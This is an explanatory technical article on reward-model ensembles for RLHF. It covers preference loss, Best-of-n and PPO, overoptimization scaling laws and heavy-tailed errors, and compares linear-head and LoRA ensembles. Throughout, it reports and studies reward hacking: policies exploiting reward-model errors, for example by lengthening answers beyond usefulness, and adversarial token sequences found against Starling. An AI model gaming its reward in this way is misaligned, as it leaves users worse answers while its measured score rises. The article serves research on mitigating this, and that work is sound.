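# Reward-Model Ensembles for RLHF: Linear-Layer and LoRA Variants

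## How reward models guide language models, and how their errors are exploited

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that its answers are closer to what people prefer. A model trained only to predict the next word of internet text often ignores instructions or makes up facts, and nobody can write a formula for a good answer that a computer could optimize. RLHF instead uses a second model, called the reward model, which learns to score answers from human comparisons. RLHF then trains the language model, called the policy, to produce answers that score higher.

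A reward model's score is only an estimate of an answer's quality, and some answers score too high by mistake. Training pushes the language model toward high-scoring answers, including these. Reward-model ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models, are one attempt to reduce the effect of such errors.

### The three steps of RLHF

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the now-standard RLHF method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* and used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into the instruction-following InstructGPT.

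The first step is supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and GPT-3 was trained on these, with about 13,000 prompts in the training set. The second step is reward modelling. Labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. In the third step, optimization, the policy answered another 31,000 prompts without human input. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifted the policy towards answers that scored well. Developers can repeat the last two steps, collecting new comparisons on the newer policy's answers. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

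Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give two reasons to collect comparisons even when demonstrations already exist. People find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have a single correct example to imitate.

### What a reward model computes

A reward model is a language model with its last layer swapped out. That last layer normally turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next word. Engineers remove it and attach a layer with a single output. What remains of the original network is the backbone, a Transformer (the architecture behind most current language models). It reads the prompt x and the answer y and produces a long vector of numbers, φ(x,y), usually its final hidden state. The new layer is the linear head.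 It multiplies each entry of the vector by a weight and adds up the results:

r(x,y) = η · φ(x,y)

In a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the vector has 4,096 entries, so the head needs about 4,096 weights, while the backbone has billions. Much of the interest in efficient ensembles comes from this difference in size.

To train the model on comparisons, one needs a rule that connects two scores to a human choice. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ as

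P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Write y_w for the answer the labeler chose and y_l for the one the labeler rejected. The training loss for that comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice:

loss = −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))

Suppose the reward model scores one answer 1.5 and the other 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeler will pick the first answer. If the labeler does pick it, the loss is 0.31 and the update widens the gap a little. If the labeler picks the other answer, the loss is 1.31 and the update pushes the scores in the opposite direction, nearly three times as strongly. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same results, because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted their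 reward model's output after training so that the human demonstrations had an average score of zero.

InstructGPT's reward models predicted labelers' preferences almost as well as the labelers agreed with one another, which was about 73% of the time. In a cross-validation test, the models matched the preferences of labelers whose data they had trained on in 72.4% of comparisons, and those of held-out labelers in 69.6%. They therefore still disagreed with the labelers in more than a quarter of comparisons.

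### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest way to use a reward model is Best-of-n, which involves no further training. The policy writes n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Increasing n optimizes more strongly against the reward model.

Researchers measure how hard with the KL divergence, which compares the optimized policy π with the policy before optimization, π_init. It is the average, over answers that π writes, of log[π(y|x)/π_init(y|x)]. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For Best-of-n the standard formula is

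KL = log n − (n−1)/n

and the derivation is short. Rank all possible answers by score and let u be the fraction of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than a given one. For a single random answer, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density, and since log u then averages −1/n, the formula follows.

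The formula for KL divergence under best-of-n sampling gives 1.2 nats at n = 8 and about 3.6 at n = 100. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, went up to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats. Sampling 125 times as many answers as at n = 100 therefore added fewer than five nats. Generating and scoring that many answers for 1,000 prompts took roughly 700 hours on an A100 GPU.

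The formula is an upper bound, although many papers have treated it as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample in which a model has only two possible answers, both equally likely. The true divergence then cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n grows, while the formula increases without limit. The bound is tight when every answer is so unlikely that the n samples are almost surely all different, which is a fair assumption for paragraph-length text but a poor one for yes-or-no questions.

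### PPO and the KL penalty

Best-of-n has to generate and score n responses for every prompt. The alternative is to train the policy itself, usually with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) developed PPO for simulated robots and Atari games. One round of PPO on a language model goes as follows.

1. The current policy answers a batch of prompts.
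2. The reward model scores each complete answer, and the algorithm subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting policy: R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_init(y|x)].
3. A separate value network predicts how much reward to expect. The difference between the reward and this forecast is the advantage.
4. The update makes choices with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, within a limit. Once the new probability of a good choice exceeds the old one by a set margin, often 20%, the objective stops rewarding any further increase.

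Schulman and colleagues tested the limit in the fourth step on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best run scored 1. The average score was 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 without any limit.

That limit applies to each update, whereas the penalty in the second step limits the policy's total change from the starting model. If the policy has become 20 times as likely as the starting model to write a certain answer, the logarithm of that ratio is about 3, and with β = 0.05 the answer loses 0.15 points. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those in the reward model's training data.

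The penalty does not correct a wrong score. The policy that maximizes R on average gives each answer a probability proportional to the weight π_init(y|x)·e^(r(x,y)/β). If β = 0.1 and the reward model overrates an answer by one point, that answer's weight increases by a factor of e^10, about 22,000, just as it would if the extra point were correct.

### Overoptimization

In an early study, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarization policies against one reward model, from lightly to heavily optimized, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse even as their predicted quality kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference. This pattern, in which the learned reward keeps rising past some point while true quality stalls or falls,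 is called overoptimization or reward hacking.

Measuring the effect in detail with human judges would take a huge number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. Most later work on ensembles has borrowed this method. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels and kept the rest for validation. Finally, they optimized a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n and PPO, and scored the answers with the gold model throughout, which costs almost nothing compared with asking people.

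The gold score rose, peaked and fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fit the results:

Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

PPO: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each proxy (this β is unrelated to the penalty weight above). Roughly, α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors lower it. For Best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is lost at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The Best-of-n curve was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 and held when tested at n = 60,000.

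Larger proxies had a smaller β, so policies could be optimized further against them before the gold score fell. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A policy trained with a KL penalty followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence as one trained without it, and only stopped earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result could depend heavily on their training settings.

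The pattern also holds for *direct* alignment methods, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the PPO curve fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. A gold model is still an imperfect substitute for human judgment. Its labels in the 2022 study contained no noise, whereas Coste and colleagues report that human annotators typically agree with each other in only 60% to 75% of cases. It may also share errors with proxies of the same family, and it cannot reveal where human labels themselves miss what people want.

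### Why the errors are there to find

Reward models make errors partly because a few tens of thousands of comparisons have to represent human judgment on every prompt and every answer. Collecting more labels helps slowly. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the data raised their reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) analyze a theoretical model in which the policy's best achievable improvement grows as the square root of either log M or K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds roughly log M, moving the policy further therefore brings no benefit and risks overoptimization.

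They tested how peak gold score depends on the amount of data, M, by raising M from 600 to 300,000, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The score followed the predicted curve closely. Five hundred times as much data increases √(log M) by only about 40%. The curve's exact shape is less certain than its slow growth, because a plain logarithm fit about equally well for the smallest proxy.

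The other reason is that the reward model learns from answers that earlier policies wrote, and optimization then produces answers of a different kind. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, attribute the problem their ensembles address to this combination of limited data and unfamiliar answers.

Limited accuracy alone would not make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy score equals the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true score. Each point gained by selecting on the proxy then yields half a point of true quality on average, so more selection still gives better answers. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to the shift in answers. In their example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a reward model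 may learn that longer is always better, and a policy optimized against it will keep lengthening its answers well past the point where this helps. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier measured a bias toward length. When labelers improved a summary with an edit that also shortened it, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

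An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the results, such as by averaging them or taking the lowest. If the members make different mistakes, an answer that one overrates will often get a lower score from the others, which makes the combined reward harder to exploit. Training and storing several full-sized models takes a lot of compute and memory, so Zhang and colleagues had the members share one backbone. They gave each member either just its own linear head or a linear head and a LoRA adapter, which is a small add-on to the backbone.

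## Why several reward models can err less than one

Each ensemble member's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus an error. Part of that error is common to all members, perhaps because they learned from the same mistaken labels. The rest belongs to one member alone, for example because of the random numbers in its training run. For member i,

score_i = q + c + u_i

where q is the true quality, c the common error and u_i the member's own error. Averaging the scores leaves q and c unchanged, but the members' own errors partly cancel.

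### How far averaging reduces the error

Suppose each member's total error has variance σ² across answers, and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The common part then has variance ρσ², since it is all that two members' errors share, and each member's own part has the remaining (1−ρ)σ². The own parts are uncorrelated, so averaging k of them divides their variance by k:

variance of the average error = σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/k]

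If ρ = 0, three members cut the error variance to a third. If ρ = 0.7, three members cut it only to 0.8σ² and ten to 0.73σ², and adding more can never bring it below 0.7σ². *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), which applies the same formula to shrinking AI benchmarks, likewise concludes that adding more models of similar behavior does not remove the correlated part. Small ensembles still achieve most of the possible reduction, because k members achieve a fraction 1 − 1/k of it for any ρ, which is two thirds for three members and nine tenths for ten.

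The correlation between members' errors varies from pair to pair, but this matters little because ρ can stand for the average correlation over all pairs, as *Hear Both Sides* (2026), a paper on debates between language models, points out. Unequal accuracy is a bigger problem. If one member has error variance 1 and another has 4, and their errors are uncorrelated, their average has error variance (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25, which is worse than the better member alone.

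Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that every member shares. If every member adds half a point to long answers, the average does too, however many members there are. This bias can change which answer Best-of-n picks, whereas a bias that raised every answer's score equally would not, because Best-of-n only compares scores.

### A worked example with Best-of-n

If true quality is normally distributed with variance τ², and the scoring error is independent of quality and normally distributed with variance σ², we can easily calculate how much a smaller error variance improves the answer that Best-of-n returns. The expected maximum of n standard normal draws, m_n, is about 2.51 for n = 100.

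1. Scores have variance τ² + σ², so the winning score is on average m_n·√(τ²+σ²) above the mean.
2. Gao and colleagues show that, of any such lead in score, a share τ²/(τ²+σ²) is true quality on average. The rest is error.
3. Multiplying the two gives the expected true quality of the chosen answer: τ²/√(τ²+σ²) · m_n.

For an ensemble, the variance of the average error replaces σ². The table shows the results for τ = σ = 1 and n = 100, with quality measured relative to the mean of all answers. The inputs are illustrative assumptions, not measurements of real reward models.

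| Scorer | Error variance | Winning score | True quality | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.00 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Three models, ρ = 0.7 | 0.80 | 3.36 | 1.87 | 1.50 |
| Unlimited models, ρ = 0.7 | 0.70 | 3.27 | 1.92 | 1.35 |
| Three models, ρ = 0 | 0.33 | 2.90 | 2.17 | 0.72 |
| Perfect scorer | 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0 |

The winning response gets a lower score from the better scorers because less of that score is error. An ensemble of three models with uncorrelated errors does better than an ensemble of any size in which the correlation between models' errors is ρ = 0.7.

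An alternative to adding reward models is to sample more answers. Under the same assumptions, a single model would need about 560 answers instead of 100 to match three uncorrelated models, but only about 150 to match three models with ρ = 0.7. In the second case, generating 50 more answers may well take less compute than running two more reward models.

### When a larger n makes the answer worse

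If the errors are normal and independent, true quality keeps rising with the number of sampled answers, n, roughly as √(2 log n). The fall in true quality that Gao and colleagues observed requires errors that have heavy tails or are larger for bad or unfamiliar answers.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If a reward model's error is heavy-tailed and true quality is not, the very highest scores are more likely to come from a huge error than from high quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, under the same condition, training with a KL penalty can fail because some policies reach an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence, while their answers are no better than before training.

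The proof constructs such a policy, which writes answers scoring above a high threshold t with probability c/t, for a constant c, and otherwise behaves like the starting policy. This raises the average reward by about c. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times log(1/p), where p is the starting policy's probability of writing an answer that scores above t. Under a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises. With normal errors, the divergence would grow in proportion to t. Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite result for errors that are light-tailed and independent of quality. In that case, relaxing the KL penalty raises true quality without limit, provided quality has no upper bound.

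Best-of-n cannot concentrate on a few extreme answers in this way. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, the winning score grows no faster than a power of log n. The winner's quality can still fall. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the case where true quality is bounded and the error is independent of it. With normal errors, the winner's quality rises toward the best possible as n grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exactly exponential, it levels off. With heavier tails, such as Student's t, it eventually returns to the quality of a randomly chosen answer.

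Averaging delays this fall but does not prevent it. As Kwa and colleagues note, a large sum of heavy-tailed variables usually comes from one extreme value, so one member's large overestimate can still make the average far too high. If the probability that a member's own error exceeds t falls as t^(−a), then for large t the average of k independent errors exceeds t about k^(1−a) times as often as a single error does. With a = 3 and three members, that is one ninth as often, but the probability still falls only as t^(−3). Taking the lowest score gives more protection, since every member would have to be far wrong at once.

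So far there is little evidence that real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, Starling 7B-alpha and a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Starling's scores were approximately normal for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, but harder to classify for random strings of tokens. The team also searched for token sequences that Starling scores too highly. If a policy wrote the best sequence they found in 1% of its outputs, it would diverge by more than 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. However, light-tailed scores are only evidence of light-tailed errors, not proof, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs.

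Kwa and colleagues instead think the decline that Gao and colleagues saw happens because the size of the error depends on the quality of the answer. In their example, quality is normally distributed, and the reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes normally distributed errors on mediocre ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, but selecting for ever higher scores eventually selects mediocre answers, because only they can receive extreme scores.

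*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) turns this idea into a formula for tasks where each answer is either right or wrong. Let the scores of right answers be normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers normal with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, accuracy first rises with n and later falls. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at about

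n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, the turning point n* is about 7. If averaging several members narrowed the difference in standard deviations to 0.25, n* would rise to about 3,000. An ensemble could therefore raise n* substantially, provided the extra variation in wrong answers' scores comes from errors that differ between members. Averaging would not remove variation that all members share.

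To see how common such failures are, Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with automatically checkable answers, sampling up to 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 model-task pairs, the top eighth of answers by score were correct at least as often as the average answer. The other six were all on one Python programming benchmark, where the answer Starling-7B picked from 32 was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than a random one. Failures were rare at this scale, but sampling 32 answers cannot detect a turning point at n = 3,000. PPO can also reach answers that the starting policy would almost never write.

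### What makes the members differ

The correlation ρ depends largely on how developers build the ensemble. The easiest way to make members differ is to change the random seed, which sets each member's starting weights and the order of its training data. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) found in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* that this made members differ enough when neural networks were trained from scratch.

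Reward models have less room to diverge because they start from a pretrained language model. A new seed typically changes only the data order and the starting weights of the linear head. If the backbone is frozen and only the heads differ, even these changes may have little effect. As Liu and colleagues explain, fitting a linear head to fixed features is a logistic regression. This regression normally has a single best solution, and long enough training approaches it from any starting point.

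Developers can also train each member on different data. In bagging, each member gets a random sample of the training set, drawn with replacement and as large as the original. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, so members differ more but each learns from less. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made results worse in their experiments. The variance formula shows how the two effects can cancel. The average of three members with σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.7 has an error variance of 0.8. If resampling lowered ρ to 0.5 but raised each member's error variance by 20%, the average would still have an error variance of 1.2 × (0.5 + 0.5/3) = 0.8.

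Separate LoRA adapters let each ensemble member change how the backbone represents an answer. Members that differ only in their linear heads share one representation, so no head can recover important information that the representation leaves out.

Pretraining a separate backbone for each ensemble member takes the most compute of any option. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) did this in *Helping or Herding?* with T5, a family of language models from Google. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five models that differed only in their random seed, which controlled the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each one five times per task, again with different seeds, to get 25 reward models for every task and size. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds generalized better than ensembles that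 differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat single models. All 25 models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary held-out data, so that measure would not have revealed the benefit. Their scores diverged on the answers that optimization produced, and diverged more when the models came from different pretraining runs.

### Disagreement as a warning

Besides a more accurate average score, an ensemble provides a measure of uncertainty. Where training data is plentiful, separately trained members give similar scores because the data largely determines them. Far from the data, the scores depend more on random differences in training and tend to spread out. A wide spread is therefore a sign that an answer may be unlike the training data.

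This use of neural-network ensembles goes back to Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, whose work made the term "deep ensembles" standard. They train the same network several times, five by default, from different random starting points and average the predicted probabilities. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, a single network misclassified 22.2% of test images, five networks together 19.1%, and ten 18.7%.

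To test the warning signal, they trained networks on images of handwritten digits and then showed them letters, for which every possible output was wrong. As the ensemble grew, its predictions for letters became less confident, while those for digits stayed confident. Another method, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a single network, remained highly confident about some letters. But the ensemble's members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like the digit 1, so the warning signal was weakest there.

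The members' scores for one answer differ only through u_i, because q and c are the same for all of them, so disagreement can't reveal the shared error c. The variance between members therefore estimates only (1−ρ)σ² of the total error variance σ², which is 30% when ρ = 0.7. Although disagreement is good evidence that something is wrong, agreement is much weaker evidence that a score is right.

The uncertainty estimate is also noisy in small ensembles. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives its typical relative error as √(2/(k−1)) for k members with normally distributed scores. That is about 71% for five members and 47% for ten, and reaching 10% would take about 200. Five members are enough for most of the gain from averaging, but they give only a rough idea of how uncertain any single score is. Developers can still use this estimate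 to lower the rewards of answers the members disagree on, or to choose which comparisons to send to human labelers next.

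## Linear-layer ensembles: several scoring heads on one shared model

A linear-layer ensemble gets several scores out of one reward model by attaching several linear heads to its backbone. Each head has its own weights η_i, but all k heads read the same feature vector φ(x,y), so member i scores an answer as

r_i(x,y) = η_i · φ(x,y)

The backbone does almost all the computation and runs once per answer, no matter how many heads there are. The following outline shows how Zhang and colleagues build such an ensemble.

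1. Take a language model that has already learned to follow instructions from demonstrations, and remove its output layer.
2. Attach k linear heads, each with different random weights.
3. Run both answers of a comparison through the backbone and score them with every head.
4. Compute the preference loss for each head and average the k losses.
5. Update all the heads and the backbone together.

To see what the last step does, write Δ = φ(x,y_w) − φ(x,y_l) for the difference between the features of the chosen answer and those of the rejected one. Head i gives the labeler's choice the probability p_i = σ(η_i·Δ). Gradient descent then moves head i by a small multiple of (1−p_i)Δ. It also changes the backbone so that Δ shifts in the direction

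(1−p_1)η_1 + (1−p_2)η_2 + … + (1−p_k)η_k

If three heads assign the labeled choice probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, their weights in this sum are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The head that fits the label worst has the most influence, but the backbone gets only one combined update, which changes the input to every head.

Because the heads share the same features, the average of several linear heads is itself a linear head, whose weights are the averages of theirs. An ensemble that averages its members' scores therefore ranks answers exactly as a single reward model with those weights would. Training is also nearly the same when the heads give similar probabilities, because the backbone then receives roughly the gradient it would get from the average head alone. Averaging should therefore gain little over a single reward model, although Zhang and colleagues got better answers with three averaged heads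 than with one. Rules that depend on differences between the heads, such as taking the lowest score, can produce rankings that no single linear head could.

### Why the heads become alike

Zhang and colleagues warn that sharing the Transformer may considerably limit the members' diversity. With a frozen backbone, the heads tend towards the single best solution of a logistic regression, and the curvature of the loss shows when that solution is unique. For one head's total loss, the curvature is the matrix

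H = Σ p(1−p) ΔΔᵀ

where the sum runs over all training comparisons. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating the uncertainty of reward models, uses this formula with an extra term for a penalty on large weights. Since p(1−p) is always positive, the loss never curves downwards in any direction. In other words, it is convex, and a head cannot get stuck in a separate valley of its own.

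A convex loss has exactly one minimum if the comparisons vary in every direction of the feature space and no head can rank all of them correctly. If some head could, scaling up its weights would always lower the loss, so the weights would keep growing until training stopped. A head is unlikely to match every label when there are tens of thousands of noisy ones, so the random starting points normally matter only if training ends early.

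Training the backbone makes the overall problem non-convex. But with plain gradient descent and small steps, an update on a comparison that two heads share still can't increase the distance between their weights, however the backbone changes. The head that gives the labeler's choice the lower probability gets the larger update along Δ, which brings the two heads' predictions for that comparison closer together. The optimizers that developers normally use rescale each weight's step, so for them the result is only approximate. The heads' scores can still spread apart if the backbone makes the features larger.

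Some differences between the heads survive training, and they are useful because they affect scores where the data gave no guidance. Suppose each answer has two features, and two heads start with weights (0.2, 0.5) and (−0.2, −0.5). If the training comparisons differ only in the first feature, both heads learn the same first weight, say 1.0, while the second weights stay at 0.5 and −0.5. An answer with features (1, 0) then scores 1 with both heads, but an answer with features (1, 2), unlike anything in the comparisons, scores 2 with one head and 0 with the other.

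Real feature vectors have thousands of entries, but the differences between three heads span at most two directions. If an answer is unusual in some other direction, all three scores shift by the same amount, so comparing them doesn't reveal that the answer is unusual.

Image researchers have reached a similar view of frozen backbones. In *LoRA-Ensemble*, Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues (2024) describe a baseline with several classification heads, each with its own random seed, on a frozen vision Transformer. They write that identical features fundamentally limit the heads' diversity and that the heads probably converge to similar solutions.

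Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measured how much the scores from such heads differ. They trained ten linear heads on a frozen Gemma-2B-IT, a small language model from Google, and scored the answers in RewardBench, a standard test set of preference comparisons. Scores ran from 1 to 20. For each comparison, they computed the variance across the ten heads of the preferred answer's score and of its margin over the rejected answer's score.

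| RewardBench category | Mean variance of the score | Mean variance of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Chat-Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

If the heads' errors on the two answers were independent and similar in size, the preferred answer's lead would vary about twice as much as a single score. It varied far less, so much of the apparent disagreement came from heads that scored both answers too high or too low by the same amount. The preference loss cannot correct such an offset. On reasoning problems, the ten heads gave the preferred answer almost the same lead, but on chat the standard deviation of the lead was about 1.5 points, so freezing the backbone does not remove all diversity.

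Offsets between heads affect conservative scoring, which uses the lowest score. If one head scores every answer several points below the others, its score is almost always the lowest, and the ensemble ranks answers like a single reward model. A large constant offset also makes raw variance misleading, because it adds to the variance regardless of the answer.

### Keeping the heads apart

One way to preserve differences is to pull each head back towards its own random starting point during training. The loss for head i becomes

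preference loss + (μ/2) · ‖η_i − η_i,start‖²

where μ sets the strength of the pull. Near its minimum, the preference loss is approximately a parabola in each direction, with some curvature h. Minimizing the sum of the two terms gives a final weight of

(h · best weight + μ · starting weight) / (h + μ)

All heads share the same best weight, so a fraction μ/(h+μ) of their initial difference remains. With μ = 0.1, the heads keep about 1% of their difference in a direction that the data determines well (h = 10) and 91% in a direction about which the data contains little information (h = 0.01). Stopping training early has a similar effect because weights move slowly in directions of low curvature, but the pull toward the initial weights preserves the differences however long training continues.

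The drawback is that each head keeps part of a random guess. A stronger pull toward that guess increases disagreement between heads on unfamiliar answers, but it also increases each head's error. Averaging the heads' scores cancels part of that error.

*RewardUQ* uses this pull in an ensemble of 20 heads on a frozen backbone. The heads are small neural networks with two layers of 128 units, so their loss is not convex and different starting points can also lead to different solutions. The team tried three strengths of pull, including zero, for each of several backbones. A strong pull worked best for some backbones, and no pull worked best for others. A second penalty, on the square of the sum of the two answers' scores, keeps each head's scores centered near zero. *RewardUQ* calls this step crucial because unintended offsets would otherwise inflate the estimated uncertainty, and says practitioners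 often overlook it.

A more recent variant gives each head its own random network that stays fixed during training. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this variant in a model that scores each step of a solution by the chance that it leads to a correct answer. The fixed networks kept the heads diverse but reduced accuracy when their influence was too strong. Ensembles of 10 to 100 heads performed about equally well.

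The performance of heads on a frozen backbone also depends heavily on the choice of backbone. In *RewardUQ*, ensembles of heads on a frozen, general-purpose Qwen 3 model did worse than ensembles that also adjusted the backbone. The frozen ensembles improved greatly when they were built on Skywork-Reward-V2, a version of Qwen 3 already trained as a reward model on about 26 million preference pairs. Freezing the backbone therefore makes most sense when developers can start from a good reward model rather than an ordinary language model.

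### Three heads compared with three models

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, tested whether three heads on one trainable backbone protect PPO as well as three separate reward models do. They used models from OPT, Meta's family of open language models. The policy and the reward models each had 1.3 billion parameters, and a 6.7-billion-parameter model supplied the gold scores. The prompts came from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions. The researchers made 25% of the preference labels wrong to imitate disagreement among human labelers.

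The team ran PPO with three rewards: the score of a single reward model, the lowest score from three separate models, and the lowest score from three heads on one shared model. They trained for 15 epochs, long enough for overoptimization to appear, and averaged each result over three random seeds.

With the single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Ahmed and colleagues report that the three-headed model avoided this decline and reached gold scores similar to those of the full ensemble. They show curves but give no effect sizes, so the experiment supports the claim that the two are roughly as good as each other, but doesn't show how large a difference it could have missed.

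Each of the three models in the full ensemble trained for three epochs, while the three-headed model needed only one. The full ensemble therefore required nine passes of a backbone through the preference data, compared with one for the three-headed model. When Ahmed and colleagues cut the full ensemble's training to one epoch, it no longer prevented overoptimization. They note that earlier work had used five or more epochs, as Coste and colleagues did.

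Ahmed and colleagues suggest that three heads need less training than three separate models because the multi-head design copes better with features that the data leaves underspecified, but they do not test this. The result is more puzzling given the gradient argument, which implies that after one epoch a three-headed model should be about as accurate as one separate model, and its heads should differ less than separate models do. The experiment used three seeds and a single dataset, so chance or a detail of the training settings could explain part of the result.

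Besides the shorter reward-model training, Ahmed and colleagues claim that a shared backbone saves time and memory during PPO. Both follow from the design, since PPO loads and runs one backbone instead of three, but the paper measures neither.

Ahmed and colleagues also examined calibration, or how closely a model's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated reward model gives many comparisons a 90% probability, it is right on about 90% of them. They computed these probabilities from the three heads' scores in several ways, including the mean and the minimum. Probabilities based on the minimum were too cautious, and where the model was most certain, it was right even more often than it predicted. They see this as a sign that the minimum acts as a regularizer and makes PPO less likely to exploit errors. That link is speculative, because caution on ordinary comparisons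 need not carry over to the unusual answers that PPO finds.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, had earlier found less support for using disagreement to detect errors. They trained ensembles to judge summaries and measured how well disagreement between members predicted the ensemble's error. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two always rose together, never exceeded 0.36. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the difference from their own findings to the task, since they consider their prompts more open-ended than summarization. But elsewhere in their paper they describe the dataset as emphasizing closed questions with a well-defined answer, such as the number of planets in the solar system.

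They also wrongly describe Gleave and Irving's ensemble as linear heads on a shared backbone. Gleave and Irving gave each member its own copy of the language model with a new random final layer, then fine-tuned every weight on a separate random half of the comparisons for each member. Gleave and Irving suspect that disagreement was a weak signal because all members started from the same pretrained model and so remained similar. If separate copies trained on different data stay too similar, heads that share every feature are likely to have the same problem, at least without a method for making them differ.

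The choice of three members also rests on a misreading. Ahmed and colleagues cite Coste and colleagues as finding no gain from a fourth or fifth member. But Coste and colleagues reported a "noticeable gap" between three and four members, with little difference in most cases between four and five, and concluded that four or five would probably work best. The full ensemble in the OPT experiment was therefore smaller than they recommended, and a larger one might have outperformed the three heads.

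More heads might have helped the shared model too, with very little extra compute. But Ahmed and colleagues suggest that three may be close to the best number, because further heads could add more noise than useful diversity. Qiao and colleagues saw no such harm with 10 to 100 heads, though their task was different and their fixed random networks kept the heads diverse.

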